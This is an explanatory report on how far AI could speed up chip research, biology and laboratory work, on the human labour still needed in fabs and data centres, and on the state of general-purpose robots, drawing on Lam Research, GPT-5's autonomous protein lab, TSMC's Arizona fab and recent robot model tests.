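Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, has measured how much it helps to choose experiments well. Nearly half the steps in chipmaking use plasma, an electrically charged gas, or other complex chemistry to add or remove material. For each of these steps, engineers typically test about a hundred combinations of pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, out of possibly trillions, at more than $1,000 a test. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes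 a game in which engineers and algorithms had to find, at the lowest cost, settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape in a simulated wafer.

The best engineer spent $105,000. Junior engineers spent about twice as much as senior ones to make the same progress. Three algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. They did much better when the engineer did the rough tuning and then handed over to them. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000.

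Halving the cost didn't necessarily halve the time, because the engineers tested about four settings at once, while the algorithms tested one and waited for the result. In the game, each test cost $1,000 and each batch cost another $1,000, so $105,000 would pay for 21 batches of four or 52 single tests. If each batch takes a day regardless of size, the batches of four take 21 days and the single tests take 52.

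Running tests in parallel saves time, but each further saving requires many more tests. If the right temperature for a process lies in one of 1,000 narrow ranges, and each test shows only whether a temperature is too high or too low, engineers running one test per round need ten rounds. With nine tests per round, they can narrow the range tenfold each time and finish in three rounds. They need 31 tests per round to finish in two rounds, and 999 to finish in one. Real processes have many settings that affect one another, which makes the number of tests grow much faster.

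Simulation can eliminate rounds of experiments only if it predicts their results well enough. Kanarik and colleagues argue that engineers will keep needing new data close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most and existing models are least reliable. A simulation is also unlikely to include a problem that nobody knows about, as with HSQ.

Even a modest speed-up of chip research could make up for the shortage of EUV machines. In the AI 2027 forecast, computing power per unit of chip area rises 1.35-fold a year. If research went 2.5 times as fast and manufacturers kept up, it would rise 1.35^2.5, or about 2.1-fold, a year. With the growth in EUV machines that ASML's plans allow, sales of AI computing power would then grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

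Bringing a new chip process into production would take a few years, because fabs have to install tools for it and then raise the share of chips that work. According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, reaching a commercially acceptable share after a design is finished takes about a year for an advanced process, compared with three to six months for a mature one. New process generations would also arrive more often, so some of ASML's new machines might have to replace old ones instead of adding to the total.

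Forethought is more optimistic about how far chip research could speed up. It estimates that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would increase only the thinking, so each doubling would achieve less, but Forethought still expects it to more than double computing power per dollar. The estimate comes from a period when companies added laboratories and test wafers along with researchers, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with a thousand times as much thinking and the same number of wafers.

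### Amodei's case for fast biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei estimated that in biology, cell cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies in people years or even decades. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, still predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

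Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. He then asks how much this extra intelligence would achieve when other things are scarce, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, the supply of good data and people's willingness to change their rules and habits. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict, and nothing can get round the laws of physics.

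Amodei expects high returns because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that about once a year biologists find a powerful new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

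He doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too much would have to go right the first time. In the ten-year project above, even with instant thinking, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting experiment time to a quarter, from four years to one. A hundredfold speed-up would require cutting it to a fortieth, or about five weeks, which is less time than many single animal experiments take.

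Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If a good drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several attempts within his 5-to-10-year timeline, each building on the last, rather than the one or two they could make if each attempt took five years.

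Sceptics in biology have long said that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that AI would also design and direct experiments. This answers the complaint about data quality, but the experiments would still take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a century of technological progress within a decade, but expects drug development and particle physics to speed up less than mathematics or computer science, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

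Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he lists can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei does expect AI to get around some of them eventually, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal tests. Researchers would first have to show that the new test predicts the old one's results, which means running the slow experiment at least a few more times.

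The CRISPR example is good evidence that biology was short of ideas, but weaker evidence about how much experiments slow research, because it leaves out the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. A country's worth of AI biologists would produce many more ideas that work and many more that fail, and somebody would have to test them. Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore seems plausible for new laboratory methods, where a test takes days or weeks, but less so for treatments whose benefits or harms take years to appear. He says himself that research on ageing would need an early sign in the body that reliably predicts how long people will stay healthy.

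### Inside a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory tries to speed up the experiments themselves. Software chooses what to test, machines carry out the work, and the results go straight back to the software. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built one around the AI model GPT-5. They used it to find cheaper recipes for making proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria, a method known as cell-free protein synthesis. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how it worked:

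1. GPT-5 proposed recipes for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and some control samples.
2. A program checked the design and rejected it if, for example, a reagent was missing or the volumes were not allowed.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the design into instructions and scheduled the machines. Each machine stood on its own cart, and robotic arms and a track carried the plates between them.
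4. Dispensing machines added the salts, sugars, DNA and bacterial extract, with a total of 20 millionths of a litre in each well.
5. The plate sat in an incubator at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
6. Another machine measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent.
7. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next plates.

The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only sugars in the wells.

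People still did a lot of the work. They prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the machines' instructions for running experiments. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, they bought the ones that were available. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so nobody tested them. People also had to deal with problems no one had planned for, such as ingredients coming out of solution.

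One of these repairs improved precision as much as thousands of extra experiments would have. In the early plates, copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%, partly because the machines did not dispense some liquids accurately. GPT-5 flagged the variation in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff diluted some reagents and changed others until the typical variation fell to 17%. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so matching this precision without the repair would have taken at least five times as many wells.

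It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got access to the internet and the paper describing the previous record, and Ginkgo's staff had just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. GPT-5 did show some insight of its own, since it had suggested several of the record recipe's key ingredients before it saw the paper. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that AI was not solely responsible for the gains, and quotes someone who doubts that biology will ever do without laboratory experiments.

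The results also depended on the container. The record-breaking recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. The recipe with the highest yield in the plates, 0.78 grams per litre, made less than the record-breaking recipe in tubes. Staff tested the tubes by hand, so the record relied on a manual check of the automated search's findings. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins, only nine appeared in detectable amounts. Researchers have to repeat the most promising experiments under the conditions in which the results will be used, just as they have to test at larger scale the AI training methods that worked in small runs.

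### How much of the wait is unavoidable?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and the project it reports supports this. The project's six 20-hour incubations add up to five days, less than 3% of its six months. The rest included preparing materials, running hundreds of plates on shared machines and making improvements between rounds. The last three rounds took two months, so the team was already getting faster.

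Fabs have plenty of avoidable waiting too. Semiconductor Engineering reports that wafers spend more of their time in a fab queuing for machines than on anything else. Wafers usually travel in groups of 25, and each must wait for the whole group to finish a step, so a step that takes one minute per wafer can hold each wafer for 45 minutes. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time. Van Gerven reports that the company hopes to cut a wafer's total time in the fab from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders. Rapidus also plans to feed measurements from every wafer into AI models that help engineers find faults sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

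The table compares how long three kinds of experiment take now with how long they might take if laboratories removed the avoidable delays.

| Experiment | Time taken | Possible minimum | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of protein recipes at Ginkgo | About 30 days | 20 hours of incubation | 36-fold |
| One pass of a 2-nanometre wafer | About 120 days | 15 days, Rapidus's target for urgent orders | 8-fold |
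| Approval of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine | 9 months | 2 months, in Amodei's view | 4.5-fold |

All three minimums are optimistic. The first leaves out the time needed to fill and measure the plates, the second is a company's promise, and the third is one person's opinion about an emergency. AI has so far had much smaller effects on real fabs. Wang cites an industry analysis that found machine output rose 3–5% in selected uses, but this does not necessarily shorten the wait for any particular chip.

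In protein synthesis and chipmaking, most of the delay appears to come from queues, preparation and repairs, which better planning and automation can reduce. In medicine, more of it comes from the time bodies take to respond. Automation can do little about that except help researchers choose treatments that work well enough to need smaller trials.

If Rapidus meets its target, six learning cycles would take three months instead of two years. But a fab can rush only a few wafers at a time, because each one that jumps the queue delays the others. Keeping machines free for research would avoid this, but the fab would then make fewer chips. AI systems that proposed thousands of promising experiments would soon fill the queue again. TSMC already has no wafers to spare, so it would have to choose between making chips for its customers and testing better ones.

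## What work do people still do in making and running AI hardware?

Machines do most of the repetitive work in making AI hardware, while people do most of the work that varies from day to day, such as installing machines, adjusting them and finding out why they failed. Some of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which is workers' unwritten practical know-how. A shortage of people with this knowledge seems to have delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab by up to a year.

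### From the mine to the data centre

There seems to be no full count of the people who keep AI hardware running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra says she would like someone to make one. The best figures available come from individual companies. In 2025, ASML had more than 44,000 employees and sold 535 machines of all kinds, according to its *Strategic report*. The employee count excludes the staff of its 5,100 suppliers, which provide about 80% of the materials and parts in its products. TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025.

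| Stage | What machines mostly do | What people still do | Known headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Melt, purify and slice silicon | Run furnaces, repair equipment, do odd jobs at each mine | None for AI's share |
| Chipmaking tools | Simulate designs, predict failures | Design, assemble, install and repair tools | Over 44,000 at ASML |
| Fabs and packaging | Carry, process and inspect wafers | Tune processes, maintain tools, trace faults | 90,557 at TSMC |
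| Power and networks | Generate power and carry data | Build and repair lines, connect cables | None for AI's share |
| Data centres | Run the computing and cooling | Build, wire and repair the site | A few thousand builders per site |
| Transport | Drive some vehicles | Load, unload and drive the rest | None for AI's share |

Lee thinks that many of the remaining manual tasks are small but widely scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies a mineral that chipmakers need, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever its machines can't. Other workers climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. A machine that does 99% of such a job still needs a person nearby for the rest, so automation can cut the hours of work much faster than it cuts the number of people. (A later section asks how many people AI would need in all.)

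### Inside a modern fab

At TSMC, an automated system carries wafers between tools, and software schedules which wafers each tool processes next. Other software checks wafers for defects and equipment for signs of failure. TSMC is now extending this automation to advanced packaging, and had to develop a new kind of wafer carrier to do so.

TSMC employs 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals, and half of its whole workforce has a master's degree. During 2025 the number of technicians rose by 2% and professionals by 10%, while revenue rose by 32%. Higher prices and more advanced chips explain some of the extra revenue. Even so, the figures suggest that TSMC can grow without hiring many more people for routine work, although it has still needed many more experts.

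Fabs employ few people for the amount of computing power they produce. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million wafers in 2025, or about 166 per employee. At that rate, the 61,000 logic wafers in a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators would take about 370 people a year to make. Advanced wafers need more work than average, so the real number could be several times higher, and it doesn't include workers at memory makers and toolmakers. Even so, it is probably smaller than the few thousand people who build the data centre.

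The toolmakers' own engineers do much of the repair work. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, who work day and night in fabs around the world. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the job of one of them, Edison Alameda, who looks after EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. He starts his day by reading the night team's report on the past 12 hours. Engineers on site work on the machine while he studies its data remotely, plans the repair and, if he can justify it, asks the customer for more time on the machine. If they can't solve the problem, specialists in particular parts of the machine step in. The local team resolves about 95% of problems and takes the rest to colleagues elsewhere in the region.

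Much of Alameda's work is reading data and deciding what to do, which AI could in principle do without hands. ASML already uses AI to predict failures and chatbots to help its engineers search the company's records, and it is developing AI agents to trace the causes of faults. But it says its newer and more complex machines, such as EUV, "still rely heavily on human expertise".

Fabs would gain more from faster repairs than from lower wages. ASML says a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. At €1,000 a minute, downtime of 1% over a year would cost about €5.3 million, enough to cover TSMC's average pay and benefits for about 40 people for a year.

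Robots have begun to do some of the physical maintenance. A typical fab has hundreds of tools that need regular, complex maintenance, according to Semiconductor Digest. In December 2024, Lam Research introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm already in use in several advanced fabs. It cleans the chambers of etching machines and replaces worn parts, but a human operator controls it (Price 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*). Fabs buy such robots partly because they can't fill all their technician openings, as Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* reports.

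The chip industry's showcase maintenance robot still needs an operator, and ASML still relies on people to diagnose EUV machines. SEMI, the industry's trade association, therefore seems too optimistic when it argues that technology is no longer the obstacle to a fab that runs itself, and that the remaining problem is getting tools, robots and software from different companies to work together. Common standards would help with planned maintenance, where the steps are known in advance, but less with faults that nobody has seen before.

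### What happened in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and hoped to start production by late 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said there were too few workers with the skills to build a chip factory (Fortune, 2023). TSMC was sending about 500 technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*.

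Liu had a reason to stress the shortage, because TSMC was asking the US government for visas for these technicians, but others in the industry agreed with him. EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient* quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that people in only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, had spent decades refining the skill of building fabs.

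Permits also slowed the project. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that they take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which sets time limits for some approvals. Slow permits help explain why the original schedule was long, but they are a less likely reason for a delay that TSMC announced after tools had begun to arrive.

High costs mattered more to whether TSMC would build in America at all. Its founder, Morris Chang, called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". He was speaking from experience. TSMC's WaferTech fab, which opened in Washington state in the 1990s, took four years to run normally, and its profit margins stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on identical products. The Arizona plant has done better and made a profit in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026).

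Once the Arizona fab was running, it soon matched TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that its share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues point out that engineers in Taiwan had spent more than two years perfecting the process. Arizona also began with small chips of around 100 square millimetres, while Nvidia's largest are close to 800. If a wafer has one fatal flaw for every ten square centimetres, spread at random, about 90% of the small chips will work but only 45% of the large ones. So the result shows that TSMC could copy a mature process to a new country, which is easier than developing one there.

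People carried much of the know-how. Three of the five main construction firms came from Taiwan, and TSMC sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers on three-year postings. TrendForce reported that these postings were ending in 2026 and that there were still few experienced local people to replace the engineers. *ASU-TSMC program propels semiconductor careers* (AZ Big Media, 2026) reports that Arizona State University now trains students in a programme it developed with TSMC, and that some have begun to graduate.

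Suppliers also need know-how. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on the gas company Linde. After an outage at Linde's plant, impure gas entered the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million that quarter, although Patel and colleagues don't say how much of the fall the outage caused.

The second Arizona fab will show how much the local workforce has learned. TSMC planned to start installing tools there in the last quarter of 2026 and start production in the second half of 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). That would be about a year from tool installation to production, compared with at least two years for the first fab.

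If TSMC keeps to that plan, the shortage of skilled staff will have delayed one fab by up to a year and later ones by less. The shortage could become more serious if TSMC has to staff many fabs at once. TSMC began its fifth Arizona fab in December 2026, and more than 18,000 people should eventually work on the site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). TSMC's workforce grew by about 6,700 in 2025. At that rate, filling 18,000 jobs would take all of the company's growth for almost three years, and it is also building 13 fabs in Taiwan.

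### If every chip worker vanished

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and many of these details aren't in any textbook.

TSMC's Arizona fab doesn't show whether new workers could learn the job without experienced ones, because experienced people were there to teach them. Even with such help, WaferTech took four years to start running normally. TSMC's training also suggests that much of the knowledge comes from practice. The company plans for 70% of learning to come from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from courses.

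Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how while the experts are still available, because automating their work is profitable. Lee doubts it would be that profitable, since fabs have already automated most routine tasks and might not run much faster without people. The potential savings on wages support his doubt. TSMC spent NT$396 billion on pay and benefits in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and replacing every employee at no cost would raise its profit by less than a quarter. But Cotra is thinking mainly of new fabs, which customers badly want and which need trained staff, and Lee agrees that building more of them would be profitable.

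Companies have begun to record what their workers know. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. AI could learn from such records and from the data that ASML's machines collect from more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts. It is less clear how much of a technician's skill these records capture. For example, they may include the setting that solved a problem but omit the settings that the technician ruled out by listening to a pump.

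Cotra also argues that AI may become such a good learner that it can work out missing know-how from textbooks and experiments, even if it does the job badly at first. The evidence on tuning chipmaking processes is mixed. In Lam Research's etching game, described in the last section, algorithms that started with no knowledge rarely beat the best engineer, but they halved the cost when an engineer did the rough tuning first. Those algorithms could not read a textbook, so today's AI systems might do much better.

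At a hundred tests per step and $1,000 a test, using trial and error to separately retune each of the 300 to 500 steps that involve plasma or other complex chemistry would cost $30 million to $50 million, less than 1% of the cost of a $10 billion fab. Finding problems that appear only when all the steps are combined would be slower, since six full passes through the fab would take about two years. On these figures, AI that learned as well as a good engineer could retune a working fab in a few years rather than decades.

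Repairs would be harder to learn this way, because a mistake could wreck an EUV machine rather than just spoil some wafers. These machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and there are only a few hundred in the world. If the toolmakers' staff had vanished too, nobody would be making spare parts. ASML keeps enough parts near its customers to meet more than 99% of requests within a day, but those stocks would run down. This is the best reason to take Lee's "decades" seriously, since restarting the fabs for good would mean restarting thousands of suppliers as well.

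In reality, the experts are unlikely to disappear all at once. AI systems can learn from them for years, as new staff in Arizona learned from Taiwanese engineers. That makes Cotra's view more plausible, if the experts are willing to teach their replacements.

### Electricians and construction crews

The shortage of electricians and builders is more a shortage of workers than of rare knowledge. In November 2026, electricians in Abilene, Texas, were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Contractors have added benefits on and off the site to attract workers, Obando (2026) reports in *‘It’s about taking care of people’*. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, warns that a lack of skilled workers could slow data centres despite the billions of dollars available for them. The often-quoted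 figure of 349,000 workers needed in 2026 covers all American construction, so it is a poor measure of this shortage.

AI companies can afford to outbid other employers. Suppose 4,000 people build a gigawatt data centre over two years, and employing each of them costs $100,000 a year. The total would be $800 million. Tripling their pay would add $1.6 billion, about 3% of the $50 billion the data centre costs with its chips. Other builders can't afford such an increase as easily. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) found that data centres were pushing up wages in the skilled trades and making homes and other buildings more expensive.

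By raising pay, employers can attract workers from other sites much faster than they can train new ones, but some of those workers leave jobs that data centres depend on. The staffing company Kelly Services advises data-centre employers to recruit from telecommunications companies and grid operators (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). When line workers leave grid operators for data centres, fewer remain to build and repair the grid, where getting a new connection already takes longer than building a data centre.

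## How close are robots to doing manual work?

Robots can now fold laundry, pack orders and load trucks without a person steering them, but only small numbers do so commercially, and people still regularly intervene. The best general-purpose models often succeed more than 90% of the time on tasks they were trained on. When the task, the robot or the home is new, they succeed roughly 55–80% of the time. Better control would prevent many of these failures. Whether robots could then relieve the shortage of technicians and electricians depends more on how long their hardware lasts and how much repairs cost.

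### How a model moves a robot

An ordinary factory robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. A general-purpose robot runs a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes one such model, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026.

The largest part of π0.7 is Gemma 3, an existing model that can interpret pictures and text. Physical Intelligence added a smaller network that refines random numbers into a short sequence of joint movements that fits the instruction, the recent camera images and the position of the robot's joints. The robot carries out part of the sequence, then the model computes a new one from fresh images. For longer jobs, a second model splits an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". A third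 can generate a picture of how the scene should look after each step, which shows details the words leave out, such as where to grip the handle.

Much of the training data comes from people operating robots. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), quotes fellow roboticist Benjie Holson's description of the process. An operator moves a second copy of the robot's arms, or wears a virtual-reality headset, and repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. The model then learns to imitate the recordings.

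Robots can also learn by trial and error. Physical Intelligence had earlier trained specialist models this way for tasks such as making espresso, and π0.7 learned partly from recordings of its predecessors at work, including their failures. Staff labelled the recordings for speed, quality and mistakes so users could later ask the model for fast, careful work. The labels also let the model keep improving as it trained on more lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, which could otherwise make it worse.

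Simulation works well for balance and walking. The humanoid robot company Figure trained its whole-body controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. Figure randomly varied the simulations so that the controller would also work on real robots. For its next model, Helix 2.5, it used recordings of people doing everyday tasks. Figure says it collects about 35 minutes of these recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock.

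### New tasks and new homes

The best results of 2026 come from the developers' own tests. Generalist, another robotics company, has tested its GEN-1 model on simple tasks. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tried Helix 2.5 in homes its robots had never entered. For comparison, the table includes an outside test from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model.

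| Model | What the robot had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Simple tasks, after an hour of robot data for each | 99% |
| π0.7 | Tasks from its training | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or known tasks on a new kind of robot | 60–80% |
| Helix 2.5 | Three known chores in 30 new homes | 56% |
| π0.5 | New tasks | 24% |

These tests differ too much for the table to rank the models. Generalist also says that GEN-1 works about three times as fast as the previous best models.

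Figure tested its robots in rented homes on three chores they had learned elsewhere: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes"), a tidying trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys without a person stepping in for safety. A robot that handles each toy correctly 96% of the time will put away all 14 toys in only 56% of attempts, but at 99% per toy it would succeed in 87%. Small gains in reliability therefore make a big difference to long jobs.

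Among new tasks, π0.7 also struggles most with long ones. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when asked to, but it made good progress when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence then used those spoken instructions to train a model that gave the steps itself, and π0.7 did about as well with that model as with the person. If this works more widely, staff could teach a robot a new job by explaining it instead of recording hundreds of demonstrations. But Ai and colleagues caution that their training data is so varied that they can't be sure which tasks were truly new.

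Tests by outsiders have mostly covered older models, and the results are worse. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning cut π0.5's success rate on two-armed tasks by 64%. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.7 copes much better with unusual wording, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup. Independent testing on real robots is slow because it takes a lot of work. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena, a leading comparison, relies on volunteers, who have often not completed their assigned evaluations.

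### Robots in paid work

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described how two partners were using an earlier model, π0.6. A Weave Robotics robot at a laundry business ran without help 92% of the time, and an Ultra robot in a warehouse packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

The laundry robot therefore needed a person's help for about five minutes in every hour. One remote operator could help at most 12 such robots, and only if no two needed help at once. That would still save a lot of labour. The order-packing company also has a remote team that helps its robots, and it told Physical Intelligence that better models had made the team's work less tiring.

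Employers need to know how long a robot can work between failures, as well as how often it succeeds. At 165 items an hour, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time fails about every 7 minutes. At 99% it fails about every 36 minutes, and at 99.9% about every 6 hours. A robot with GEN-1's success rate would still need someone nearby or online during every shift, unless it could recover from its own mistakes.

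Some robots already do heavier work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader scooping up material and loading it into a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. Nobody sits in the machine, though someone could be watching from elsewhere. Robot.com, which began with pavement delivery robots, had placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers by June 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026) ("Delivery-robot start-up moves into humanoids"). One of the humanoids works at a golf course in New York, where it loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders.

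Each of these robots does a narrow set of jobs that its owners have prepared it for. Developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which builds two-armed robots, needed only four days to get one to smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly. But Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need a whole company. Physical Intelligence itself had no revenue yet in October 2026, when it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

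### Brains or bodies?

Ajeya Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because they are poorly controlled, as driverless cars once were. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that hardware is not the bottleneck at all. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work through such simple hardware, Binder argues, a capable enough AI could too. Engineers could also mount tools directly on the robot's arms, so it would not need to hold tools made for human hands.

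Brooks, who has spent decades building robots and now makes wheeled ones for warehouses, thinks dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that sense light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman picked up a match and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

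Slowness alone would not make robots useless. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked day and night would do about as much in a week as a person does in 40 hours. When a reader raised a similar point, Brooks replied that he was arguing about whether robots could learn the tasks at all, not about speed. He believes they won't learn them with current methods, which train on the wrong data, so his objection is partly about robots' software as well as their hardware. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded after engineers found good ways to record and represent sound, pictures and text, and nobody has done the same for touch.

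Recent results count against the strongest version of this argument. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions as sensor data, yet it can peel vegetables and make espresso. Brooks had cited Holson's "robot Olympics", a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, to illustrate what humanoids would have to master. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of such tasks by fine-tuning a model for them. π0.7 can now make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out without that fine-tuning.

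Holson had predicted part of this success. He noted that folding towels and T-shirts needs only 1 to 3 centimetres of precision and little control of force, so a robot can do it by sight. Finer work remains harder. In the outside test, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a ring onto a peg, although it had trained on both tasks. Brooks had criticised Figure for trying to teach dexterity through video alone. The company has since moved towards his view on hardware, adding touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms.

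The clearest evidence that control software matters comes from Figure's tests in 30 homes. When the company used the same robots and the same training for each chore, but left out the earlier training on recordings of people, the success rate fell from 56% to 9%. The hardware hadn't changed, so worse control must have caused most of the extra failures.

A test by Ai and colleagues suggests the opposite. They asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt using a pair of large industrial arms. The operators had folded shirts with smaller robots, but neither they nor the model, π0.7, had done so with these arms. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. Since people did about as well as the model, the arms or the controls probably caused many of the failures. But the operators might have improved with practice, as Binder's example of skilled amputees suggests.

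Timothy B. Lee worries more about wear. He imagines a robot that works for a week before an elbow motor fails and it has to go back to the factory. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs, so he mostly agrees with Binder about hands but not about durability. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that the most common robot hand still has two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

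Walking robots could also injure people by falling, so Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, and it needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. He expects many "humanoids" to end up on wheels, as Robot.com's already are.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. At a quarter of human speed, it would do about $1,260 worth of work a week and take 24 weeks to pay for itself. If it broke down weekly, as in Lee's example, a $1,000 repair bill each time would use up most of that weekly value. The success rates above don't measure repair costs, so they don't answer Lee's objection. Control is the main obstacle to getting robots to do more kinds of work for now, but durability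 could become the main obstacle to using them in large numbers.

### Waymo and Starship

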